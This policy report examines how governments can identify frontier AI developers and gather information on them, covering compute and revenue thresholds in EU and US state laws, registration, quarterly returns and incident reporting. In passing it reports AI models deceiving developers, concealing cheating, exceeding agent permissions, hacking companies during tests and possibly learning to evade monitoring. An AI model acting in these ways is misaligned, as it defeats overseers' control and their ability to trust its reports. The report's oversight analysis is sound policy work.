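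David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, raised this objection to a draft federal bill with a 10^25 threshold. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said that Anthropic had written the bill and that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", though some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. The arithmetic supports his prediction if 10^25 is the only test. Legislators could meet the objection by keeping the threshold and exempting small companies.

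How to count computing is also open to dispute. Developers often restart failed runs from an earlier point, and they use existing models to write training data for new ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computing used in these ways counts, and what a regulator should do about a model that keeps learning after release. They also imagine a covered model that discovers a better design, which the developer then uses to train a successor below the threshold.

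Further training after the main run used to make up about 1 percent of all training operations, and by 2025 observers put it at 10 to 20 percent. If the 6 × 10^25 operations in the example covered only the main run, the total would be 7.5 × 10^25 with further training at 20 percent of it, and 10^26 with further training at 40 percent. A developer close to the limit could therefore change its legal position by changing how it counts operations. Regulators would have grounds to suspect this if several models came in just under the limit.

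### The lines in four laws

Three American states and the EU have put compute thresholds into law. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of California's statute, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains New York's amended text. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is an earlier version of the bill that the governor signed on 6 July 2026. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* confirms that the signed law has the same compute and revenue thresholds.

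| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model line** | Above 10^25 operations, the law presumes "systemic risk"; the European Commission can add models below the line | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| **Company line** | None | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, for the heavier duties | Same as California | Same as California |
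| **Link to the territory** | Developer places the model on the EU market | None in the definitions | Model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state | For the filing duty, same as New York |
| **How a developer identifies itself** | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | No separate filing | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed yearly |
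| **Who can move the line** | Commission | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Legislature, with yearly advice from a new state office | Legislature, with yearly advice from the state emergency agency |
| **Start** | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for the filing; January 2028 for safety frameworks and audits |

Lawmakers deliberately aligned the American laws. New York's first version also required a model to cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but lawmakers dropped that test to match California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models across the country.

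The revenue threshold creates two tiers. Any developer with a model trained using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", which must report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each release. Heavier duties, such as a published safety framework and summaries of the risks from internal use, apply only to a "large frontier developer". Affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold, so a laboratory with no income is still large if its parent has enough revenue. An independent laboratory that has raised billions but sells nothing stays in the lighter tier, because investment is not revenue. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that first passes the threshold in February remains in the lighter tier until the following January.

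By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions. The statute directs it to prefer tests that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, lists the choice of which companies must report among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

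### Unreleased, modified, open and foreign models

The state definitions cover a developer from the moment it starts to train a large enough model, even if it never releases the model. But the developer must issue its public report only when it "deploys" the model. Giving a model to an outside firm mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a contractor could use a model for months without triggering that report.

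The EU's duties fall on companies that place a model on the market. A recital, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that used a model only for its own AI research might therefore have no duties under the Act until it released the model.

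Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model. California and New York add the computing used for fine-tuning to the model's original total, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold of 10^26 operations by splitting training into stages. But both states define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train the model. A start-up that uses 10^22 operations to adapt another company's model therefore appears to fall outside this definition, even if the combined total is above 10^26.

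The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For the 6 × 10^25 model, the threshold would be 2 × 10^25. Both approaches spare small firms, but they also miss anyone who removes a model's safeguards, which can take very little computing.

The state definitions do not exempt **open-weight models**, whose weights anyone can download. Publishing weights is a form of deployment because it lets others copy and modify the model. The EU excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if the model has systemic risk. In each case the duty stays with the original developer.

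**Foreign developers.** EU rules cover any company that offers a model in the EU and require companies based elsewhere to appoint a representative there. New York's law would apply to a Chinese developer that used more than 10^26 operations to train a model if a hospital in Buffalo ran that model on the hospital's own computers. Collecting information or a fine from a company with no American office would be much harder for the state.

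### Company size as the line

In July 2025, the Carnegie Endowment published Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for basing rules on the company. Ball co-wrote it before joining the White House and has since moved to OpenAI. Their rules would cover any developer that spent a large sum, for example $1 billion, on general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plans to in the current year. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms develop AI at the frontier, and they expect this group to change more slowly than the technology.

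Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with medicine and finance. Drug regulators approve one product at a time, because a pill does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's safety depends on what it does every day, so many of its duties depend on its type and size. They think AI developers are more like banks. A developer might hire a saboteur, let a rival steal a research secret, or run dozens of small models that are more dangerous together than any of them is alone. A rule that applies to one model at a time would not cover these risks.

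With a company-based rule, regulators also don't have to define a "new" model. Developers constantly adjust their models and the software around them, so if each new model triggered a report, companies and regulators could argue over whether a change was big enough to count. Under the proposal, a covered company would report at regular intervals on any major new capability it had found in any of its systems, and would file an extra report before a major decision.

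One objection is that companies would split their spending among several legal entities. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, an attempt would be obvious. Their answer is persuasive for subsidiaries but weaker for an independent partner that does the research under contract, which is closer to what the banks did before 2008.

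They have less to say against the objection that dangerous abilities may spread to small firms. If a company that spends $50 million can build a model that helps people make biological weapons, a $1 billion threshold will miss it. They admit they have no very good answer, though they argue that the largest developers would still need rules of their own. Officials would probably discover the gap when a model from a company they had never contacted matched the previous year's best. California's legislators included a finding in their law that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

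Spending is a better test than revenue for finding a new laboratory, because a company has to pay for research before it can sell the result. But spending is harder to measure, because a company like Google would have to decide which engineers, chips and data centres to count as general-purpose AI, and it would have a reason to count as few as possible. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a mixed rule, in which a model trained with more than 10^26 operations triggers duties that cover everything the company does. California's law, signed that September, is close to this.

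### Activity as the line

A rule can instead apply to anyone who does a particular thing. The 2002 American register of dangerous germs covers every laboratory that possesses a listed agent, whatever the laboratory's size or purpose. For AI, the activity might be using models to automate AI research, or letting AI agents act on outside systems without approval. Such a rule would cover a small company doing something risky and exempt a large one that isn't.

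Who must report depends largely on how narrowly legislators define the regulated activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that covered AI systems involved in important decisions about jobs, loans and other services. A small business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write a risk plan and an impact assessment, because the site's algorithm helps determine who sees the advertisement. Rules about how customers use AI also apply too late to address problems that arise in training, which customers can seldom detect.

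A rule that covered a few activities inside developers would avoid most of these problems, which come from basing the reporting requirement on use. But each company would first decide for itself whether its work qualified. It could describe automated research as ordinary software engineering, and officials would have no list of other companies to compare it with. Regulators would also struggle to define the activities, since too broad a definition would soon bring in piles of reports about harmless uses, and with too narrow a one they might learn of an unlisted activity only after it caused an accident.

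### Asking the suppliers

A regulator can also learn about developers from the companies that sell them computing power. Banks must check who their customers are and watch for suspicious transactions, a duty called "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that the US government require similar checks from firms that rent out computing power, partly to get warning of sudden advances. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these firms should have legal obligations in AI oversight.

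Under such a scheme, a cloud provider would verify a large customer's identity and owners, measure its computing use, and tell the government when that use passed a set amount. Heim and Egan point out in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that providers already measure each customer's use for billing and can cut off access at any time. A large run would be hard for a provider to overlook, because 10^26 operations would keep 30,000 of the chips from the earlier example busy for just over three months.

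The largest gap in reporting by cloud providers is that some developers own their data centres and so have no provider to report them. Others could hide a training run by splitting it among providers. If ten providers each supplied 3,000 chips, each would see only a tenth of the run and might fall below the reporting threshold, so officials would have to combine their figures to detect it. Customers can also rent through a front company or from a foreign provider. Several of the biggest cloud companies develop AI themselves or invest in developers, so customers may not want them to examine what the computing is for.

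Issues in Science and Technology's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* describes an example of failure. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips remotely through Amazon Web Services. Reuters journalists discovered this by searching Chinese procurement documents.

The same article calls the lack of American oversight a "glaring gap", although both the Trump and Biden administrations had proposed customer checks. In January 2021 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying foreign cloud customers. Three years later, under Biden, the department published a draft that would also have made providers report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement rested on Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Even if the department adopted the whole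 draft, it would cover only foreign customers, and officials would still have to ask American companies whether they were renting enough computing power to train a frontier model.

Chip makers could help identify the companies that own their hardware. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas the goods that nuclear exporters control each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. A yearly list of the largest buyers would therefore require reports from very few firms. He also suggests allowing only developers that accept oversight to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. That would be a strong incentive, but it would turn a reporting duty into something close to a licence. Belfield concedes that his approach would matter less if efficiency improved greatly or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

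### Registration

Registration is the easiest requirement to start with, and officials need to know which companies exist before they can ask them for anything else. New York and Illinois both require large frontier developers to register by filing a disclosure statement. The developer gives its name, addresses, main owners and three contacts for officials. It also pays a share of the state's cost of administering the law. Illinois will publish a list of the companies that have filed, without the contact details.

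A form like this takes a company little time and contains almost nothing worth stealing. In an emergency, officials would already know whom to call. It also gives them a list to compare with records of chip sales and cloud customers, and with the satellite and power data that outsiders use to find data centres.

The two states' registers will still be limited. They cover only companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most of which officials could already name, and they omit planned training runs. The penalties are also light. The earlier Illinois text sets a fine of $1,000 a day for failing to file, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the smallest covered company's revenue.

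A more useful register would cover any company planning a training run above 10^25 operations, whatever its revenue, and record the run's expected size and start date. A low threshold would do less harm here than in the bill Sacks criticised, because companies that crossed it would only have to fill in a form. Heavier duties could still begin at 10^26 operations or above a certain level of spending. Officials would have to add up related runs and lower the threshold as efficiency improved, and some start-ups would register models that turned out to be unremarkable.

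Developers may fear that registration will grow into licensing. In both states a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model without a current statement, and the agency in charge decides what else the form must contain. Neither text requires a developer to pass a safety test before filing. But New York's office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, can write rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes, so it could add questions without going back to the legislature. To reassure developers, legislators could fix the list of questions in the statute, but they would then have to amend it whenever the technology changed.

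## Collecting regular reports from developers

A register tells officials which companies exist and whom to call. They need regular reports from developers to fill in the rest of the sector map, and these should arrive on a schedule whether or not anyone suspects a problem. American financial regulators introduced several new reporting requirements of this kind after 2008, and some took a decade or more to work properly.

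### What finance built after 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, each American financial regulator collected data on the firms it supervised, but none was responsible for combining the data. In 2010 Congress created the Office of Financial Research inside the Treasury to do this and gave it power to subpoena firms. The office was slow to fill even large gaps. One was in the data on repos, in which a firm borrows cash against bonds, usually overnight. Officials had little data on many of the repos that firms arranged directly with each other, although these came to about $2 trillion on a typical day. The office did not adopt a rule to collect the figures until May 2024, almost fourteen years after Congress created the office. In the meantime, the first Trump administration had cut its staff by about a third.

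When Lehman failed, other firms struggled to add up what it owed them, partly because their systems listed its many subsidiaries under different names and codes. The *legal entity identifier*, introduced in 2012, is a 20-character code that refers to the same company in every database. A company files its name, address and registration details, and since 2017 its parent companies. Companies have to pay to renew their codes every year, and many let them lapse, so the record of who owns whom goes out of date.

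AI models need a similar code. A developer may use one name for a model in training and another for the product it sells, and that product may have several dated versions of the model behind it. An official who compares a test report with a later accident report needs to know whether both concern the same weights.

In 2008 nobody had a list of derivatives contracts like AIG's. Congress therefore required firms to report them to *trade repositories*, which are central databases that regulators can search, and the CFTC's reporting rules took effect at the end of 2012. The CFTC had specified which facts to report but not the format, so each firm used its own names and codes. In March 2013 Scott O'Malia, a CFTC commissioner, admitted in a speech that the agency's staff could not find the "London Whale" in the data. He was a JPMorgan trader whose office had lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives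 in 2012. The staff knew what to look for, because newspapers had been writing about his trades for almost a year. Firms did not have to use a standard set of fields until December 2022.

Form PF fills the gap that LTCM exposed. Since 2012, firms that manage more than $150 million in hedge funds and other private funds have had to file it confidentially with the SEC. The largest hedge-fund managers file every quarter. They report what their funds own and owe, who lends to them, and what certain market shocks would do to their value.

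The quarterly form arrives up to 60 days after the quarter ends. When the market for US government bonds seized up in March 2020, the reports on hedge funds' positions at the end of that month were not due until the end of May. The SEC has since required large hedge-fund managers to report certain sudden losses and demands for collateral within 72 hours. *Gauging Form PF* (Flood, Monin and Bandyopadhyay, 2015) also found that the form's loose definitions left managers so much room in calculating their answers that funds with quite different risks could give similar answers. The SEC and CFTC agreed on a more precise version in February 2024, which managers were to start using in March 2025. After the industry complained about the work involved, the agencies postponed it three times in 2025, the last time to October 2026.

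Archegos Capital Management did not have to file Form PF, because firms that manage a single family's money are exempt. It invested Bill Hwang's fortune in a handful of stocks, mostly through swaps with several banks. The banks held the shares, so no public filing named Archegos as an owner, and each bank could see only its own trades. By March 2021 Archegos had about $36 billion of its own money and positions worth about $160 billion. When some of the stocks fell, it could not meet the banks' demands for cash, and the banks lost more than $10 billion, about half of it at Credit Suisse.

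The CFTC's repositories could not have helped, because the SEC regulates swaps on single shares, and its own reporting rule did not take effect until that November. But the European Securities and Markets Authority found in 2022 that Europe's repositories had captured part of the build-up as it happened, though nobody had been looking for it.

### The federal reporting order of 2023

The US government briefly collected reports from AI developers. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe the training, say who held the weights and how they protected them, and share the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.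 The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

In September 2024 the department drafted a permanent rule. According to Insurance Journal (2024), it covered work on frontier models and computing clusters, cybersecurity measures, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Each quarter, a company that had crossed the threshold or expected to within six months would have had to notify the department, and would then have had 30 days to answer questions. The department expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies.

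President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had completed the rule. A duty created by executive order lasts only as long as presidents support it. States have since passed statutes.

### What the law requires now

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required each large frontier developer to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer gives the office written notice of another reasonable schedule. The developer must also publish its safety framework, review it every year, and explain any important change within 30 days.

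New York's RAISE Act will require similar confidential summaries every quarter from January 2027.

The EU's AI Act makes developers keep technical documents ready for the Commission's AI Office, but the EU does not collect quarterly reports. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the office a report on each model with systemic risk when they put it on the market, and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Charnock and colleagues point out that these reports must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models. However, the office receives the first report on a model only when the model is released. Meta refused to sign the code, though the Act still applies to it.

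On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, and it has since made its first binding requests for information. It has to explain the purpose of each request and set a deadline, and it can fine a company that gives incorrect or misleading answers. This power is stronger than California's, but officials must know what to ask for. The Office of Thrift Supervision had a similar power over AIG and never used it to get the figures that mattered.

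It is hard to say how well the California system is working. A developer that followed the default schedule would have sent at least three summaries by the end of October 2026. The law exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot tell how many have arrived or what they contain. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish yearly totals, but only for safety incidents.

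Members of Congress have also proposed federal disclosure requirements. A House bill that the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced in March would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) decide what developers of high-impact models must tell the agency and what they must tell the public. The information would include a summary of the training data, how the company trains the model, and whether it collects users' data. These facts would be more useful to customers than to an official worried about internal deployment. In September, a group of senators introduced another measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026).

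### Summaries that say little, and the right not to speak

Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a developer must disclose about its internal models. A company could therefore write that it assessed its internal use under its published framework and found the risk acceptable. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which gives a company's lawyers another reason to keep the summary short and general.

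More questions alone would not solve this. Developers can already fill in a voluntary questionnaire that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. According to Brookings, it has 39 questions in seven sections and is intended to make companies' safety measures easier to compare. But companies mostly answer in prose, and two that describe their testing as "rigorous" may be doing quite different things. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommended that policymakers set clear standards for what companies publish, but SB 53 mostly left that to the companies.

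Asking for opinions about risk is also the legally weaker option. The First Amendment limits the US government's power to make people speak, and companies have used it against reporting laws. In August 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court blocked a California rule that made online businesses write assessments of how their services might harm children. The court held that the rule probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give opinions on a disputed subject, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential. A month later the same court blocked a requirement for social networks to report how they dealt with hate speech and extremism. In December 2025 the developer xAI sued over a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data, claiming that it compelled speech and took trade secrets.

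Regulators have won cases too. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager argued that the SEC could not make it list its shareholdings. Another appeals court rejected the claim, partly because the manager had to give the list only to the SEC, which could keep it from the public. On these precedents, a confidential return that asks how many agents a company runs should be easier to defend in court than a duty to write an essay on catastrophic risk. Companies would also find the return harder to answer vaguely.

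### What to ask about internal deployment

Charnock and colleagues' paper suggests questions for these reports. The questions cover any model that a developer uses for "privileged" work, such as AI research, training or safety testing, even if customers can use it too. This avoids a loophole in definitions that count only unreleased models, because a developer could give a public model far more freedom inside the company than any customer gets. The paper sorts the information into four categories.

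| Category | Example questions | Benefit | Risk | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How far are internal models ahead of public ones? What share of internal computing do they use? | Officials learn of sudden jumps before release | Rivals learn of a new training run and speed up | Publish rounded or delayed figures |
| Usage | Which tasks do the models do, and for how long without a person steering? | Officials can judge how far an accident might spread | Reveals how the company works and may draw criticism | Publish a summary and give regulators the details |
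| Safety mitigations | What monitoring is in place? Has anyone tested whether a model can fool it? | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or the model itself, could learn how to avoid the monitoring | Send details through secure channels |
| Governance | Which uses does the company forbid? Who has access? | Shows who is responsible and where insiders could do harm | The company may avoid looking closely at itself | Keep reviews confidential |

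The paper would prioritise four questions it considers useful and fairly harmless to answer: what worrying behaviour the company monitors and how it would respond, how internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards they have, and what proportion of changes to the training system an expert reviews. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of AI changed significantly. The paper leaves open what counts as significant. One possible test is whether the change undermines the company's last written argument that its internal use is safe. If nothing important had changed, the next report could mostly reaffirm the previous one.

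Charnock and colleagues think most of the risks are manageable if the sensitive details go only to regulators and other trusted parties. That depends on the regulator's security. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system, and people traded on company results stolen from it. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, disclosed that intruders had been reading its officials' e-mail for more than a year. JPMorgan and BNY, two of the banks it supervises, then sent it less information electronically. A state emergency office would hold information that foreign intelligence services badly want. It could reduce the danger by leaving out of the reports anything that would help someone copy a model, such as training methods. The number of agents a company runs is less valuable to a thief, though it would still interest a competitor.

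Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which advocates federal regulation of AI, would require such reports nationwide. DiMolfetta reported that ARI's October framework would give the federal government a closer look at how companies use AI to build new models, at a time when a task force under Jay Clayton is shaping the government's relationship with developers.

In August, ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) had already described how the duty might work, borrowing from the SEC's rules for public companies, which file a report every quarter and a shorter one soon after any major event. Developers would report quarterly on the automation of their research and would report any material change between filings within four business days of discovering it. The duty would cover companies that have begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and have spent at least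 $100 million on training in the past year.

ARI wants numbers that an outsider can audit. Developers would report the share of computing power that autonomous work uses and the share of its output that people check. Their own estimates, such as how many researchers the AI is worth, would only supplement these numbers. Developers would also have to say whether human oversight was meaningful. For it to be meaningful, people would need, among other things, to be able to step in before an AI system's work went further, and the work would have to arrive slowly enough for them to check it properly.

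ARI answers the trade-secret objection by keeping the filings confidential and exempting them from freedom-of-information requests. Developers would publish summaries covering only safety, evaluation and oversight, and the government would publish combined figures for the industry. But with perhaps five companies reporting, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn a good deal about the other four. ARI would also penalise knowingly false statements while protecting companies that correct honest mistakes, and no company would face a penalty just for a truthful disclosure. That would remove one reason for lawyers to write as little as possible. But if a truthful answer showed that a company had broken its own safety framework, regulators could act on the breach, so lawyers would still be careful.

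### A quarterly return

The following return covers the third quarter of 2026 for Fennick Labs, an invented developer. The middle column gives Fennick's answers under the regulator's definitions. The last column gives an answer that Fennick could defend as truthful if the regulator had not defined the term in quotation marks.

| Question | Fennick's answer | Answer with the term undefined |
|---|---|---|
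| Unreleased models in use inside the company | 3 | 26, if every fine-tuned version is a "model" |
| Operations used so far in the largest current training run | 2.1 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^26, if "training" leaves out failed and restarted runs |
| Hacking tasks solved, out of 20 | Best internal model 14, best public model 9 | Best internal model 8, if "solved" means at the first attempt and not within ten |
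| Share of research computing used by autonomous agents | 38% | 6%, if "autonomous" means a day without human input and not an hour |
| Changes to training code that a person reviewed before they took effect | 24,000 of 120,000 (20%), by 30 reviewers | 108,000 (90%), if a click on "approve" is a "review" |
| Times an agent exceeded its permissions | 17, in the 30% of records searched | 2, if "exceeded" means that it did damage |
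| People with access to unreleased models | 1,670 | 1,450, if "people" means employees and leaves out contractors |
| Material changes since the last return | One: on 14 August, agents gained permission to start small training runs without approval (reported 20 August) | None, if Fennick decides what is "material" |

Without a definition of "solved", the row on hacking could mislead regulators. Fennick could report its public model's score from ten attempts and its internal model's from one. The internal model would then seem slightly weaker than the public one, though it is much stronger.

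Officials can use the number of reviewers to check the row on code. Thirty people working about 65 days each in the quarter have 1,950 working days in total. To review 24,000 changes, each would have to read about 12 a day, or one every 39 minutes in an eight-hour day, which is possible if they do little else. To review 108,000, each would have to read about 55 a day and spend less than nine minutes on each. From that figure, an official could conclude, without visiting Fennick, that most of the approvals were a formality, which is the kind of oversight that ARI's test would rule out.

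Seventeen breaches in 30 percent of the records would imply about 57 in total, if the rest were similar. If Fennick had searched the riskiest records first, the true total would probably be lower. The return should therefore include a question about how the company chose which records to search.

The two answers about access differ by only 13 percent, but the difference matters because it consists entirely of contractors, and contractors gained unauthorised access to Mythos Preview in the spring.

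Even with good definitions, the reports are useful only if developers answer honestly. Charnock and colleagues admit that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside the company can check. They think its incentive to mislead is weak, because a written record could be used against it later. That may be too hopeful when a truthful answer would delay a product worth billions of dollars. Their argument is more persuasive for numbers than for prose, because it is easier to prove that a number is false.

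### What it would cost

Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost of their proposal, but they expect most of it to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up its procedures. For a rough comparison, when the SEC adopted Form PF in 2011, it estimated that a large hedge-fund manager would need 300 hours for the first filing and 140 for each later one, or 720 hours in a first year with four filings. At $200 an hour, this comes to $144,000, about 0.03 percent of revenue for a company that just meets California's $500 million revenue threshold. If an AI company's filings took ten times as long, they would cost about 0.3 percent.

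The real cost could be higher. Agencies have an interest in understating the cost of their forms, and a developer may have to build new systems to record what its AI agents do. Difficult capability tests also need computing power and skilled staff, though large developers already run many of them before a release.

The burden would be much heavier for a small company. *AI Model Facts*, by the venture-capital firm a16z, argues that large companies can assign lawyers and policy teams to disclosure rules, while a start-up may not have a general counsel, and that differing state and foreign rules make this worse. The firm invests in AI start-ups and so has an interest in lighter rules, but the point is fair and is a good reason to limit the full return to the largest developers. A single form that California, New York and the EU all accepted would also save those companies from answering similar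 questions three times.

Governments would have to pay for people to read the returns. The Institute for Progress paper *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* urges Congress to require transparency about automated research, and recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models, which now has $10 million. California has begun to hire specialists. Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report that Ziosi worked on, has since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services. Ten developers filing quarterly would produce 40 returns a year, far fewer than CFTC staff had to review in 1998. A small team could read each one closely and call the company about any figure that looked wrong.

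## Learning of incidents, near misses and concerns from inside

A developer that reports once a quarter may tell officials about a breach three months after it happened. So regulators also ask for *incident reports*, which a firm sends soon after something goes wrong, and protect employees who come forward when the firm stays silent. Both measures are still weak for AI. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month after discovering a break-in at Australia's Medicare portal before telling the government, and then e-mailed a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

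### Choices in a reporting scheme

The designers of a reporting scheme have to decide what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, defines an incident as an event that harmed people, property or the environment, or could have. This includes near misses, such as the stuck valve at Davis-Besse before the accident at Three Mile Island. Near misses are much more common than disasters, so officials can learn from them sooner. They are also harder to define, because almost any fault could have caused harm in some circumstances.

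A short deadline lets officials warn possible victims, but early accounts are often wrong, as Anthropic's first explanation of its breaches was. Officials can ask for the basic facts within a day or two and a full account later. In its apology to Australia, OpenAI similarly admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before it finished its own investigation. The reporting rule also has to specify when the reporting period starts. If it starts when the company decides that an event qualifies, a slow internal review can delay the report without the company missing the deadline.

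Who receives incident reports affects what companies write in them. An emergency agency can warn the public quickly but may not understand a model's logs. A regulator that can fine a company can make it repair the fault, but the company will probably tell that regulator less. Public reports help other developers learn but can also help attackers. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, stresses in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that information has to reach people who can act on it in time.

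Someone also has to investigate incidents. The developer has the records and expertise to do so, but also an interest in the result. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, looked at how other industries had made these choices and proposed combining compulsory reports of serious incidents, voluntary reports of the rest, and a channel for reports from the public.

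### How aviation does it

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the collection of reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots.

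Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics can write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System about anything that seemed unsafe. NASA's analysts read each report and may call the sender for more detail. They remove names and other identifying information, and return the part of the form with the sender's name on it as proof of filing. If a hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

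The immunity is limited. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if they filed a report within ten days. This protection applies only if the violation was unintentional, did not show that the pilot was unqualified, and was the first the FAA had established against the pilot in five years.

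The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and has received more than two million since 1976. Many alerts concern small problems, such as a misleading chart, a badly marked taxiway or two navigation points with similar names, which the people responsible can correct cheaply. NASA researchers also used the reports to study how crews communicate, and their work contributed to the teamwork training that airlines now give pilots.

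The reports can't show how often anything happens. If twice as many pilots report flying at the wrong altitude, the mistake may have become more common, or pilots may only have become more willing to admit it. Pilots also have the most reason to file when they fear a penalty, so errors that could lead to one are probably over-represented. NASA does not verify most of what they write.

The voluntary system works alongside a compulsory one. Aircraft operators must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. The board investigates and makes recommendations, but it cannot fine anyone, and its conclusions about the cause of an accident or incident cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

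An AI version would need a filing period that runs from discovery, because a pilot usually knows at once that he has strayed off course, whereas Anthropic took more than two months to find the false police tip. Removing names would also protect fewer people. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but if a report described a model that applied for visas, readers would know which company it came from. The aviation immunity protects individuals, and airlines disclose their own violations through a separate programme. An AI scheme could similarly protect an engineer who admitted to leaving an internet connection open, while treating the company's liability separately.

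### Who must report under the current laws

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reproduces the definition, which has four parts:

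- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

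Only the clause on deception can lead to a report before anyone is harmed, and its conditions are hard to meet. OpenAI disclosed in September that, during training, an unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore the company's orders and conceal cheating. That is deception of the developer, but OpenAI could reasonably argue that it did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe.

From the beginning of 2027, New York and Illinois will require incident reports within 72 hours. New York's reports will go to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois's will go to the state emergency agency. Fischer and Presta find that both states use essentially California's definition of a reportable incident, and that no AI breakout so far has clearly met it.

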